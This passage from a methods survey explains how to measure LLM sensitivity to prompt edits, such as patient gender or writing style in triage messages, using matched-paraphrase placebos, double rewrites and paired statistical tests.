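When no attempt matches the target edit in size, Yang and colleagues prefer a paraphrase that is too light to one that is too heavy. A placebo that is too heavy would flip extra answers and could hide a real effect. If the target edit fails to stand out even against a lighter placebo, the reason can't be that the placebo changed too much text. However, a target edit that beats a lighter placebo may do so partly because it changes more text.

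The matching worked well for small edits and badly for large ones. These are the results for the 400 paraphrases in the triage experiments:

| Share of tokens changed by the target edit | Paraphrases | Within tolerance | Average shortfall of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5% | 157 | 97.5% | 1.6 points |
| 5% to 20% | 47 | 100% | none |
| Over 20% | 196 | 21.9% | 27.4 points |

The small edits all swapped or removed gender. The few that missed were off by about one token in a message as long as the sneezing example. Nearly all the edits over 20% were rewrites in uncertain or colourful language. The number of tokens changed was more than half the original's length in a typical rewrite and nearly six times its length in the largest.

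A paraphrase can't change the text that much and stay faithful. The colourful version of the sneezing message required 222 token operations, nearly four times the length of the original. After 50 attempts, the closest paraphrase under the target reached 142, and GPT-5.2 had to add material to get even that far. Its version describes the pain as "more of an ache than a sharp stab", which the patient never said. It also asks whether to "consider this urgent", when she had asked only whether she should be worried. Both additions could reasonably affect the decision about whether she should come in.

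Length matching can therefore work against the purpose of the placebo. It gives a fair comparison for small edits with little risk to the meaning, but for a large edit the paraphrasing model may have to invent details to reach the target length, and those details can legitimately change the medical answer. An alternative that doesn't require a set length is to send both versions of a prompt through the same rewriting process, so that its side effects cancel.

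### How the choice of placebo changes the verdict

Yang and colleagues also compared their target edits with the sentence about a family member, placed at the start of each message. The table gives the excess flip rate of the two stylistic rewrites over each placebo, in percentage points. With 100 messages, one point is one message.

| Rewrite and question | Llama 8B: over fixed sentence | Llama 8B: over matched paraphrase | Llama 70B: over fixed sentence | Llama 70B: over matched paraphrase |
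|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain, manage at home | 12 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Uncertain, needs a visit | 8 | 2 | 2 | −10 |
| Uncertain, needs resources | 0 | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| Colourful, manage at home | 26 | 17 | 10 | 2 |
| Colourful, needs a visit | 9 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Colourful, needs resources | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

With the fixed sentence as the placebo, both styles appear to influence the models' decisions. Colourful language has a clear effect on the question about managing at home in both models (p < 0.001), and uncertain language shows a similar pattern. With a matched paraphrase as the placebo, uncertain language changes decisions no more than the paraphrase does, and sometimes less, and the only significant results are for colourful language on the smaller model. The target edits and the models' answers to them are the same in both comparisons, so a researcher could reach either conclusion depending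 on the choice of placebo.

The fixed sentence is too lenient here, because it adds only nine words and the rewrites changed far more. The matched paraphrase may be too strict, though. The 70B model changed ten more of its answers about whether the patient needed a visit after the paraphrase than after the uncertain rewrite, even though the paraphrases were, if anything, lighter edits. Invented details like those in the sneezing message could explain this. The effect of uncertain language probably lies somewhere between the two estimates, but this experiment isn't enough to determine where.

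The result for colourful language on the smaller model looks more robust, even though many of its paraphrases fell short of their target length. Yang and colleagues point out that half of them reached at least 97% of the target. Their light and heavy paraphrases give a rough idea of how much the shortfall matters. On the question about managing at home, raising the share of tokens changed from 5% to 60% added eight points to the flip rate, or about 0.15 points per extra percentage point of text changed. At that rate, a shortfall of 27 points would account for about four of the 17 excess points. The estimate is crude, because the largest rewrites went far beyond 60%, but it suggests that the shortfall in length doesn't fully explain the excess.

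The choice of placebo matters much less when the target edit has a small effect. Swapping the patient's gender didn't have a significantly larger effect than either placebo on any of the three triage questions. The choice also matters little when the effect is very large. When Yang and colleagues asked the smaller model whether the patient was male, the gender swap flipped 87% of its answers, 84 points more than a matched paraphrase and 81 more than the fixed sentence.

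Small effects can still depend on the placebo, even when the edit is short. The pain treatment experiment tested whether GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, was less willing to treat Asian patients than White ones. Changing the patient's race lowered the log-odds of treatment by 0.087 compared with a fixed sentence (p < 0.001), but the difference was 0.004 compared with a matched paraphrase (p = 0.427). Researchers should choose the placebo and give their reasons before seeing the results, because they could otherwise pick one that produces the answer they want.

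### Checking that the meaning survived

A matched paraphrase is a placebo only if it leaves the case unchanged, and the most direct check is to have people compare the two versions. Chataigner and colleagues built this check into AUGMENT, their framework for producing paraphrases that resemble real users' writing. A language model rewrites a text according to one instruction, such as "use synonyms" or "make it formal". Human checkers accept the result only if it follows the instruction, preserves the meaning and sounds natural.

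The risk to the meaning varies with the type of rewording. The figures below, for paraphrases by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, combine the checkers' acceptance rates with the reasons they gave for rejection:

| Type of rewording | Accepted: GPT-4o | Accepted: DeepSeek-V3 | Rejected for changed meaning: GPT-4o | Rejected for changed meaning: DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | 84.9% | 65.2% | 0% | 0.8% |
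| Synonyms | 84.3% | 71.0% | 7.0% | 13.2% |
| Active to passive voice | 76.3% | 74.4% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| Formal style | 91.9% | 88.7% | 0.9% | 3.9% |
| African American English | 63.6% | 80.3% | 0.8% | 1.5% |

Synonym swaps changed the meaning far more often than any other type. This is a problem for length matching, which uses them for small edits and as a fallback when a paraphrase keeps coming out too long. However, the synonym paraphrases in AUGMENT changed about a quarter of the text, so replacing a single word should change the meaning less often.

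The other paraphrase types may change meaning more often than they appear to, because the checkers recorded only one reason for each rejection and put failure to follow the instruction ahead of a change in meaning. For example, when GPT-4o changed sentences from active to passive, it often left out substantial parts of the text. The checkers recorded most of its rejected paraphrases of this type as failures to follow the instruction, even though omitting information from a case also changes its meaning.

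Checking every paraphrase by hand is slow, so Chataigner and colleagues also tested automatic filters against the human verdicts. Some filters scored the similarity of the two texts, and others measured *perplexity*, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model. The filters' results matched the human verdicts well for prepositions, voice changes and dialect. They let through more bad paraphrases of the synonym and formal types, including the type that changes the meaning most often. One popular similarity score was high for nearly all the paraphrases, good and bad. No single cut-off separated good paraphrases from bad ones across all five types.

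Another option is to ask a language model whether two texts mean the same thing. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) used this approach to audit a software library of the same name. The library contains 68 ready-made edits in 11 families, from doubled spaces to full paraphrases, and applies them one at a time so that different studies can use identical edits. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters judged 313 pairs of texts and rated every formatting change as preserving the meaning, but only 74% of word-level changes such as typos and synonyms. Formatting changes are therefore the safest placebo for preserving meaning, but they leave every word in place, so they can't show what replacing a word does.

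The judge also tended to treat an added persona or emotional opening as a change to the message. A fixed sentence at the start of a prompt is a similar edit, so its neutrality also needs checking.

To check that the judge didn't simply approve everything, Tran included edits that do change the content, such as hidden instructions. The judge rated only 15% of these as equivalent, compared with 67% of the edits meant to preserve meaning. At least one of its ratings is still doubtful. It marked "What is the capital of France" as equivalent to a question that begins "Why did the capital of France", and Tran presents this as an example of a successful edit. The printed example is cut off there, but a question about why something happened can hardly mean the same as a question about which city is the capital.

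### Clinical and moral cases

Clinical cases are harder to reword safely, because a doctor's decision can depend on shades of meaning that a general equivalence check would miss. A patient who "reports" chest pain sounds more believable than one who "claims" to have it, and pain that has lasted "two days now" sounds slightly more pressing than pain that has lasted "two days". Most readers would say the two versions in each pair mean the same thing.

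The same problem affects moral judgements, because the choice of verb often implies who is to blame. "She failed to tell him" describes the same silence as "she didn't tell him", but implies that she had a duty to speak. Changing "took the money" to "stole the money" adds the claim that the person had no right to it. Grammar can matter too. Changing "the nurse gave the wrong dose" to "the wrong dose was given" leaves out the person responsible, and she is still less prominent if "by the nurse" is added at the end. AUGMENT includes this change of voice as a type of paraphrase, which is reasonable for its purposes but risky for a placebo in a case about responsibility.

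A better check in these fields is to ask people about the qualities that could affect the decision. Raters who don't know the study's purpose could read both versions and say which patient sounds sicker or more credible, or which person seems more at fault. If their answers consistently favour one version, the paraphrase has probably changed something relevant. Clinicians could also make the triage decision itself, with different clinicians seeing each version. Using human raters costs more than an automatic check, and it takes many of them to detect a slight shift, so this is most practical for a small sample of the paraphrases.

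Checking the direction of the model's own flips takes less work and can give a warning sign. If the placebo moves answers from "no visit" to "visit" about as often as the reverse, the effect looks like general disturbance. If nearly all the flips go towards a visit, the paraphrases may be making patients sound sicker. That imbalance can also have other causes. The model may react consistently to a harmless phrase, or it may already say "no" to almost everyone, which leaves little room to flip except towards "yes". The researcher can still use the imbalance to decide which paraphrases to read first.

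### Whether token count is the right measure of size

Matching edits by token count assumes that edits of the same length disturb a model about equally. Length is only a weak guide, since flips rise much more slowly than the number of tokens changed. Tran gives examples in which swapping a word for one it is often confused with turned a right answer into a wrong one without changing the number of tokens. A one-token edit can also have a large effect if the token is "not".

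Token counts don't capture where an edit falls in the text. In the MedQA experiment, the gender swap changed words throughout each question, while the paraphrase changed only one random sentence. A paraphrase confined to the sentences that the target edit changes would be a closer match.

Some words also stand out more than others of the same length. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, found that many models labelled text as negative unusually often when it explicitly described someone as White. They suspect the cause is unusual wording rather than hostility to White people. American writers often mention that a president is Black, but they rarely write "White president" because readers tend to assume it. The rarity of the phrase may itself affect the model. Swapping "Black" and "White" therefore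 changes how surprising a sentence is, even though the words are similar in length.

A placebo that replaces one common adverb with another doesn't reproduce that surprise. Researchers could match it more closely by using a language model to measure how much each edit changes the text's probability, then choosing a placebo with a similar change. For an explicit mention of race, they could add some other detail that writers usually leave out, such as that the president is right-handed. Nobody has yet shown which of these similarities matters most for a model's decisions. A study with room for two placebos could use a paraphrase of the same length and a swap in the same position, since the first controls for length and the second for location. If the target edit has a clearly larger effect than both, its length or location is less likely to explain that effect.

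## Cancelling an edit's side effects by rewriting twice

A find-and-replace script can swap the gender of a patient in a message, but making the message more polite or less certain usually takes a language model, which tends to change other things too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4o to make film reviews shorter and change nothing else, but the model also removed stray HTML tags. In other edits it corrected spelling mistakes without being asked, and its versions were generally tidier and slightly more formal than the originals. If a model responds differently to the edited text, it may be responding to these extra changes rather than the intended one.

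Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured the size of such side effects. They asked models to change three of four properties of a text (reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length) by set amounts, then compared the direction in which the text moved with the direction requested. For Llama 3.3 70B, which did best among the Llama models, the median sideways movement was 72% of the total distance, so the typical rewrite moved about as far sideways as in the requested direction. Some of the sideways movement came from making the three requested changes in the wrong proportions rather than from unrequested changes. Instructions such as "don't change anything else" didn't solve the problem.

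Other researchers filter out bad rewrites. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) instructs the editing model to leave even awkward phrasing alone. A second model judges each rewrite, a third tries once to fix any that fail, and the researchers discard whatever still fails. The filter in *RewardExplainer* (2026) checks whether GPT-4o added the intended feature to a response and whether a competing response is still better, but not whether anything else changed. Filters can catch gross errors, but a judge that sees one pair at a time may accept a minor correction that recurs in every pair and shifts the average. Discarding failures also leaves a sample of texts that are easy to edit.

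### Comparing a rewrite with a rewrite of itself

Reber and colleagues cancel an edit's side effects by comparing two rewrites, rather than a rewrite and the original. They have a language model rewrite a text to change the factor, then rewrite the result to change the factor back. For example, the original may contain typos, but neither rewrite should, so typos should not affect the comparison.

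The method was designed for *reward models*, which take a prompt and a response and score the response's quality. Developers use these scores to train language models, so a reward model that favours long answers can produce a long-winded language model. The same arithmetic could apply to a language model's decisions if the researcher rewrote the prompt instead of the response and used the log-odds of "yes" as the score.

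Let S(*y*) be the score of a text *y*, and let Re(*y*, 1) and Re(*y*, 0) be rewrites of it with and without the factor. For a text that lacks the factor, the two estimates of the factor's effect are

$$\text{single rewrite: } S(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - S(y)$$

$$\text{double rewrite: } S(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - S(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0))$$

The first compares the rewrite with the original, and the second compares it with its own rewrite. For a text that already has the factor, the rewriter removes it first and then restores it:

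$$\text{single rewrite: } S(y) - S(\mathrm{Re}(y,0))$$

$$\text{double rewrite: } S(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)) - S(\mathrm{Re}(y,0))$$

Each formula subtracts the score without the factor from the score with it, and the researcher averages the results over all the texts.

As an invented example, suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points for politeness and deducts 2 points for typos, and the rewriter always corrects typos. Here are the scores for two answers, one rude and one polite, that both contain typos:

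| Original | Original's score | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude, with typos | 4.0 | 6.5 (polite) | 6.0 (rude) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Polite, with typos | 4.5 | 6.0 (rude) | 6.5 (polite) | −1.5 | 0.5 |

Rewriting also corrects the typos, which raises the score by 2 points. The single-rewrite estimate of the effect of politeness is therefore 2 points too high for the rude answer and 2 points too low for the polite one. The double-rewrite estimate is correct for both.

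The two single-rewrite errors happen to average out here. In general, let *q* be the share of texts that have the factor. Let c₁ be the average amount that side effects add to the score when the rewriter edits those texts, and c₀ the same amount for the other texts. The error in the single-rewrite average is then

$$(1-q)\,c_0 - q\,c_1$$

A single rewrite introduces no net bias if half the answers are polite and both halves are equally untidy. If the polite answers contain more typos, it makes politeness look worse than it is.

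### When the side effects cancel

Reber and colleagues divide the properties of a text into the factor *x*, properties *z* that the rewriter leaves alone, such as the topic, and properties *e* that it may change, such as punctuation. They then make two assumptions. The first is that the changeable properties add to the score without interacting with anything else in the text:

$$S = g(x, z) + h(e)$$

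The effect of politeness may therefore depend on the topic, but not on whether the text contains typos. The second assumption is that every rewrite draws *e* afresh from the same distribution, whichever way it changes the factor and whatever text it starts from. The average difference between the two rewrites is then

$$[g(1,z) + \mathrm{E}\,h(e)] - [g(0,z) + \mathrm{E}\,h(e)] = g(1,z) - g(0,z)$$

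which is the effect of the factor alone. Their theorem also requires bounded scores and an independent random sample from a population that includes texts with and without the factor. Under these conditions, the double-rewrite estimate is right on average, and its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* as the number of texts *n* grows. Any single pair can still mislead, because the two rewrites may differ in wording by chance. The assumptions are also stricter than necessary, since the average contribution of *e* only has to be equal on the two sides.

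The second assumption fails when an edit's side effects depend on its direction. In a test reported in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (2025), Llama 3 8B edited texts to be more enthusiastic, and the edited version was more heavy-handed than a control in 84 of 100 comparisons. An edit that removes enthusiasm probably doesn't add heavy-handedness, so the difference in heavy-handedness would remain in a double-rewrite estimate.

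The assumption also fails when the first rewrite loses information that the second can't restore. One response in the RATE samples described treatment options for anxiety. To make it less helpful, GPT-4o reduced it to "There are pills and talking." GPT-4o then tried to make this more helpful, but its rewrite asked the user for more details. The scores were 0.164 for the original, 0.047 for the first rewrite and 0.040 for the second. The effect of helpfulness comes out as +0.117 with a single rewrite and −0.007 with the double rewrite, which is clearly the worse estimate.

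The first assumption would fail if politeness raised a reward model's score only in tidy text. The double-rewrite method would then show an effect, because both of its versions are tidy, even though politeness made no difference to the scores of untidy answers in the original data. The choice of scale can cause the same problem. The effects of politeness and tidying can add up in log-odds but not in probability, because a given shift in log-odds changes a probability less when it is already near 0 or 1. Log-odds are therefore the safer score for decisions.

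### Tests against known effects

To create a case with a known answer, Reber and colleagues took IMDB film reviews and added typos only to those that began with a vowel. A reward model should penalise the typos, but the first letter should not affect its score. One review, which began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", had 30% of its words misspelled and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the spelling, which raised the score to −5.6. When GPT-4o changed the opening back to a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate is therefore that starting with a vowel lowers this review's score by 2 points, while the double-rewrite estimate is that it has no effect.

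The full set of reviews showed the same pattern. The researchers also calculated a *naive* estimate without any rewriting, by subtracting the average score of reviews without the factor from the average score of those with it. As they added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

In a second test, they measured the effect of length on DistilBERT, a small model that classifies reviews as positive or negative. They selected about 9,000 reviews and raised the share of positive reviews that were long from 50% to 100%, while lowering the share of negative reviews that were long from 50% to zero. The naive estimate changed sharply. Both rewriting methods gave estimates close to zero, as they should, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted down as the link between length and sentiment grew stronger.

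A method that always returned zero would pass both tests. The researchers therefore also estimated the effect of helpfulness, which a reward model should score highly, using 5,148 responses from the HelpSteer dataset. As they increased the share of helpful responses that were also complex, the naive estimate rose, while the two rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant. The double-rewrite estimate changed least. This suggests that the method is stable, but not that it is accurate, because nobody knows the true size of the effect.

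### Estimates for real reward models

Reber and colleagues applied the naive and double-rewrite methods to several leading reward models. The naive estimates were much larger than the double-rewrite estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. The researchers suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. The Korean company NCSOFT had built one of the models to correct biases in an earlier model, including its preference for length. By the double-rewrite estimate, the newer model reduced that preference less than it first appeared to, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

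Single and double rewrites also gave noticeably different estimates. In eight randomly chosen answers to questions from ELI5, a forum for plain-language explanations, the average effect of greater length on the score was 0.019 with a single rewrite and 0.002 with a double rewrite. But the second rewrite doesn't always reduce an estimate. In ten sampled responses from HelpSteer, the effect of complexity was about −0.001 with a single rewrite and 0.006 with a double rewrite. These samples are far too small to establish the size of either effect.

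The ELI5 samples also give a reason to doubt that length bias is mostly an artefact. Four of the eight answers were originally short, and lengthening and then shortening them raised their scores by 0.025 on average. Tidier writing may explain some of this, but the answers may also have stayed longer than the originals. One was a terse list of the advantages of solid-state drives, and its first point still had an added explanation after the second rewrite. If the second rewrite only partly reverses the first, the two rewrites differ less in length than the original and the first rewrite do, so the double-rewrite estimate would miss part of a real length effect.

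*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) later used double rewrites to test four reward models and three language models that act as judges. The models preferred responses formatted as lists 89.5% of the time and wordier responses 60.1% of the time. The second figure may not measure length alone. In the paper's example, the longer answer about exercise adds a recommendation to exercise for 30 minutes a day and a claim about the hormone cortisol. If the second rewrite removes those details, their effect counts as an effect of length.

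People also judged the same pairs. The reward models' preferences differed from the majority's on only about 15% of the pairs that tested list formatting, but on more than half of those that tested vagueness or jargon. A strong preference for lists may therefore reflect what people want, so even a sound estimate of an effect doesn't show that the effect is a fault.

### Choosing between a second rewrite and a placebo

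Rewriting twice removes the systematic shift caused by rewriting from the average signed change in the model's answers. A placebo comparison tests whether the target edit changes answers more than rewording does, usually counting changes in either direction. Suppose an uncertain tone in the patient's message makes a model more likely to recommend a visit for half the patients and less likely for the other half. These changes could cancel in the double-rewrite average, but a placebo comparison could still detect them. If the tone instead shifts every answer slightly in the same direction, the average may reveal an effect too small for a placebo comparison to distinguish from the effect of rewording.

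When a language model has to make the edit, the double rewrite is therefore the better tool for estimating the average direction and size of a factor's effect on decisions. It is particularly useful for heavy stylistic rewrites, where a faithful paraphrase of matching length may not exist. It is also fairly cheap, since Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 reviews twice.

An exact substitution such as "28F" to "28M" has no rewriting side effects to cancel, so a placebo is the more useful control. However, if a language model writes the placebo, it may also tidy the text, which can raise the baseline without affecting the target edit. Neither rewriting twice nor using a placebo separates the effect of the factor from the effect of the words that express it.

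Researchers could combine the two methods by making three versions of each text. The rewriter would first produce version A, which has the factor. It would then rewrite A twice, once to remove the factor (B) and once to reword A while keeping the factor (C). All three versions would have the rewriter's tidiness. The difference between A and C would be the placebo for the difference between A and B, and the average of A minus B would give the direction of the effect. The rewriter might change less text when it only has to reword A, so researchers would need to check that B and C differ from A by similar amounts.

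## Measuring the effect beyond the placebo

Once the model has answered the original, target and placebo versions of each case, the researcher needs to measure how far each edit moved the answers and test whether the target edit moved them further than the placebo edit did. Some measures miss changes that others detect easily, and most ignore the direction of a change.

### Counting flips

The simplest measure is the flip rate. If ŷ(*p*) is the model's answer to prompt *p*, and *p*ᵢ′ is the edited version of prompt *p*ᵢ, the flip rate over *N* cases is

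$$\mathrm{FR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}(p_i) \neq \hat{y}(p_i')\right]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they don't. As an invented example, suppose a researcher tests both edits on 200 cases:

| | Placebo flips the answer | Placebo doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target edit flips the answer | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Target edit doesn't | 10 | 160 | 170 |
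| Total | 24 | 176 | 200 |

The flip rates are 15% and 12%, so the excess effect is 3 percentage points. To test it, the researcher can ignore the 14 cases that flipped under both edits and the 160 that flipped under neither, because they don't show which edit is more disruptive. In the other 26 cases, exactly one edit flipped the answer. If the two edits were equally disruptive, each of these cases would be a coin toss, and the probability of 16 or more heads in 26 tosses is

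$$\sum_{k=16}^{26}\binom{26}{k}\frac{1}{2^{26}} \approx 0.16$$

An excess of 3 points could therefore easily be due to chance. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, which Young and Matthews used to compare models' flip rates in their triage audit.

Using the same cases for both edits makes the estimate more precise. If the flip rates came from two separate groups of 200, the difference would have a standard error of 3.4 points. Because some cases flip under both edits, the standard error is only 2.5 points here. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired analysis when two models answer the same questions, for the same reason. Even so, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +8 points. If the true rates were 15% and 12%, with the same overlap, the researcher would need about 900 cases for an 80% chance of a significant result.

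Flip rates also depend on the software that extracts the answers. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a study of how models respond to reworded physics questions, drops any pair in which the software can't extract an answer. This is reasonable if such failures are rare, but it could distort the comparison if the target edit produces more of them than the placebo does.

### Agreement between original and edited answers

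Yang and colleagues also calculate two measures of how closely the edited answers follow the original ones. For a yes-or-no question, let *p*ₐᵦ be the share of cases in which the model answers *a* to the original prompt and *b* to the edited one, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A dot in place of a subscript means the total over both answers, so *p*₁· is the share of original answers that are "yes". *Mutual information* measures how much the original answer reveals about the edited one:

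$$\mathrm{MI} = \sum_{a,b} p_{ab}\log_2\frac{p_{ab}}{p_{a\cdot}\,p_{\cdot b}}$$

The *phi coefficient* is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of answers:

$$\phi = \frac{p_{11}p_{00} - p_{10}p_{01}}{\sqrt{p_{1\cdot}\,p_{0\cdot}\,p_{\cdot 1}\,p_{\cdot 0}}}$$

Suppose a model answers "yes" to 50 of 100 prompts, and an edit flips seven answers in each direction. Then *p*₁₁ and *p*₀₀ are 0.43, *p*₁₀ and *p*₀₁ are 0.07, φ is 0.72 and MI is 0.42 bits. If no answers had flipped, both measures would be 1. If every answer had flipped, φ would be −1, but MI would still be 1, because the original answer would still predict the edited one perfectly. For both measures, a higher value usually means the edit had less effect.

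Both measures are poor choices when nearly all the answers are the same. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, answered "yes" 99 times out of 100 to the triage question about resources. If an edit leaves all 100 answers unchanged, MI is only 0.08 bits, far less than in the example with 14 flips. If the edit flips only the single "no", MI falls to zero and φ becomes 0/0. The published results seem to include this case. On the resources question, the flip rates for removing the patient's gender and for the matched paraphrase differed by one message, but the φ coefficients differed by 1.00, the difference between perfect agreement and none.

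### Using the answer probabilities

Flip rate, mutual information and φ use only the model's chosen answer. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. "No" is now three times as likely, but "yes" is still the preferred answer, so none of these measures detects the change.

Measures based on the answer probabilities do register it. Let *P* be the model's probabilities for the possible answers before the edit and *Q* the probabilities after it. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* (KL) from *P* to *Q* is

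$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}$$

where *k* runs over the answers. The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* (JSD) compares each distribution with their average, *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\|Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\|M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q\|M)$$

In the example, *P* is (0.95, 0.05), *Q* is (0.85, 0.15) and *M* is (0.90, 0.10). The table compares this edit with one that moves a close decision just past the halfway point:

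| Probability of "yes" | Answer flips | KL | JSD | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 0.85 | No | 0.073 | 0.021 | −1.21 |
| 0.52 to 0.47 | Yes | 0.007 | 0.002 | −0.20 |

By every measure except the flip, the edit that doesn't change the answer has the larger effect.

KL depends on the order of the two distributions. It is 0.101 going from a probability of 0.85 to 0.95, but 0.073 going from 0.95 to 0.85. It also has no upper limit, so a few reversals of confident answers can dominate the average. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the average KL exceeded the paraphrase's by 7.67 for the 8B Llama model and 19.55 for the 70B model. The corresponding excesses in JSD were 0.70 and 0.95. JSD is the same in either order and lies between 0 and 1 (or 0 and 0.69 with natural logarithms), which makes it easier to interpret.

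Neither divergence can be negative, so their averages are above zero after almost any edit. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports the average JSD between pairs of prompt conditions, such as with and without a persona, and gives a confidence interval for each. The interval shows how precisely the researchers measured the change, but even an interval far from zero doesn't show that the persona caused it. They would need to compare the result with the JSD of a placebo edit to show that.

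### Testing the excess

For JSD and KL, Yang and colleagues calculate the excess separately for each case. If *d* is the chosen divergence, *p*ᵢ′ the prompt after the target edit and *p*ᵢ″ the prompt after the placebo edit, then

$$\Delta_i = d(p_i, p_i') - d(p_i, p_i'')$$

A paired t-test checks whether the average of these differences is greater than zero:

$$t = \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{s_\Delta/\sqrt{N}}$$

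where $s_\Delta$ is their standard deviation. Suppose the average excess JSD over 100 cases is 0.010, with a standard deviation of 0.050. The standard error is 0.005, so *t* is 2.0 and the one-sided p-value is about 0.024. In the MedQA experiment, the average JSD for the 8B DeepSeek model was 0.101 after the gender swap and 0.096 after the paraphrase (p = 0.285). For the 70B model, the averages were 0.041 and 0.032 (p = 0.016).

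Mutual information and φ have no value for a single case, so a t-test can't handle them. Yang and colleagues use a *bootstrap* for these measures and for the flip rate. It estimates how much a result would vary between samples by drawing new samples from the data:

1. Draw *N* cases at random from the original *N*, allowing repeats. Each case brings its original, target and placebo answers with it.
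2. Calculate the measure for the target edit and for the placebo edit on these cases, and subtract.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. For the flip rate, the one-sided p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference is zero or negative. For MI and φ, it is the share in which the difference is zero or positive.

In the example with 200 cases, this gives a p-value of about 0.14, close to the exact test's 0.16. Drawing the target and placebo results separately would lose the advantage of using the same cases. A thousand repetitions is few for a strict significance threshold. A p-value of 0.004 comes from only four of them, so rerunning the bootstrap could easily give 0.002 or 0.006.

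The cases must also be independent. If a study uses six paraphrases of each question, drawing them individually would count each one as a separate piece of evidence. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, instead draws whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. A bias study that includes several versions of the same patient should likewise draw whole patients.

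Researchers usually run many tests, and some will be significant by chance. In the triage experiment, Yang and colleagues tested four edits on three questions for each model. With 12 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Yang and colleagues used the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it here to about 0.004. The p-value of 0.024 in the t-test example is well above this threshold, so it would not be significant.

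*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers two corrections that are less strict than Bonferroni. Holm's method compares the smallest of *m* p-values with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that fails. If four tests give 0.003, 0.011, 0.020 and 0.040, all four pass under Holm's method but only the smallest two under Bonferroni. Holm's method still limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except simplicity. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, which suits a broad search for effects to follow up.

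All these corrections depend on counting every test. Yang and colleagues corrected for the 12 tests within each measure and model, but not across the ten combinations of five measures and two models. A reader who looks through all ten for a significant result has more than a 5% chance of finding a false one. Choosing one main measure in advance reduces that risk.

### How often each measure detects an effect

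Yang and colleagues ran a simulation to find which measures are most likely to detect a real effect. They started with the log-odds that the two Llama models gave for "yes" on each triage question. To imitate a placebo edit, they added a random amount to each case's log-odds. To imitate a target edit, they added a similar random amount for the rewording and another for the factor. They ran 1,000 simulated experiments for each combination of question, model, noise level and effect size.

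JSD and KL detected effects far more often than the other measures. They detected the larger effects nearly every time on the question of whether the patient needed a visit, with moderate noise and the 8B model. Mutual information, φ and the flip rate had detection rates near 5%, about the false positive rate expected when there is no effect. On the one-sided question about resources, mutual information and φ never detected an effect in the 8B model, however large it was. When the simulated effect was zero, the tests gave a false positive 4.3% of the time on average.

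The simulation probably exaggerates the gap, however, because it drew each yes-or-no answer at random from the model's probabilities. This added sampling noise to the flip rate, MI and φ but not to JSD or KL. Recording the model's most probable answer instead would avoid that noise. The rate of false positives was also low partly because the simulation gave both edits the same amount of wording noise. In a real experiment, a placebo may disturb the text less than the target edit does, and any of these tests can then give a false positive.

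The simulated effect was also random in direction, raising the log-odds in some cases and lowering them in others. This is suitable for measures of how much something changes, but many suspected biases push in one direction.

### The amount of change and its direction

Suppose two edits each flip 14 answers out of 100:

| Edit | "No" to "yes" | "Yes" to "no" | Flip rate | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
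| Target | 12 | 2 | 14% | +10 points |
| Placebo | 7 | 7 | 14% | 0 |

The excess flip rate is zero, but the target edit raises the share of "yes" answers by 10 points. If the question is whether to send a patient to a clinic, ten more patients in every hundred would go. Mutual information and φ don't reveal this shift either. If half the original answers were "yes", φ is 0.73 for the target edit and 0.72 for the placebo, so the target edit appears slightly less disruptive than the placebo.

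The researcher can test the direction by scoring each flip to "yes" as +1, each flip to "no" as −1 and each unchanged answer as 0, then comparing the averages for the two edits. If the flips under the two edits are independent, the 10-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points and a one-sided p-value of about 0.03.

The triage audit by Young and Matthews shows how different the two rankings can be. The table gives their results for the combined swap of gender and first name, where a flip goes against whichever version received the less urgent rating. The net shift follows from the other two columns:

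| Model | Flip rate | Flips against the female version per flip against the male version | Net shift against the female version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | −1.8 points |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | −0.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 4.4 points |
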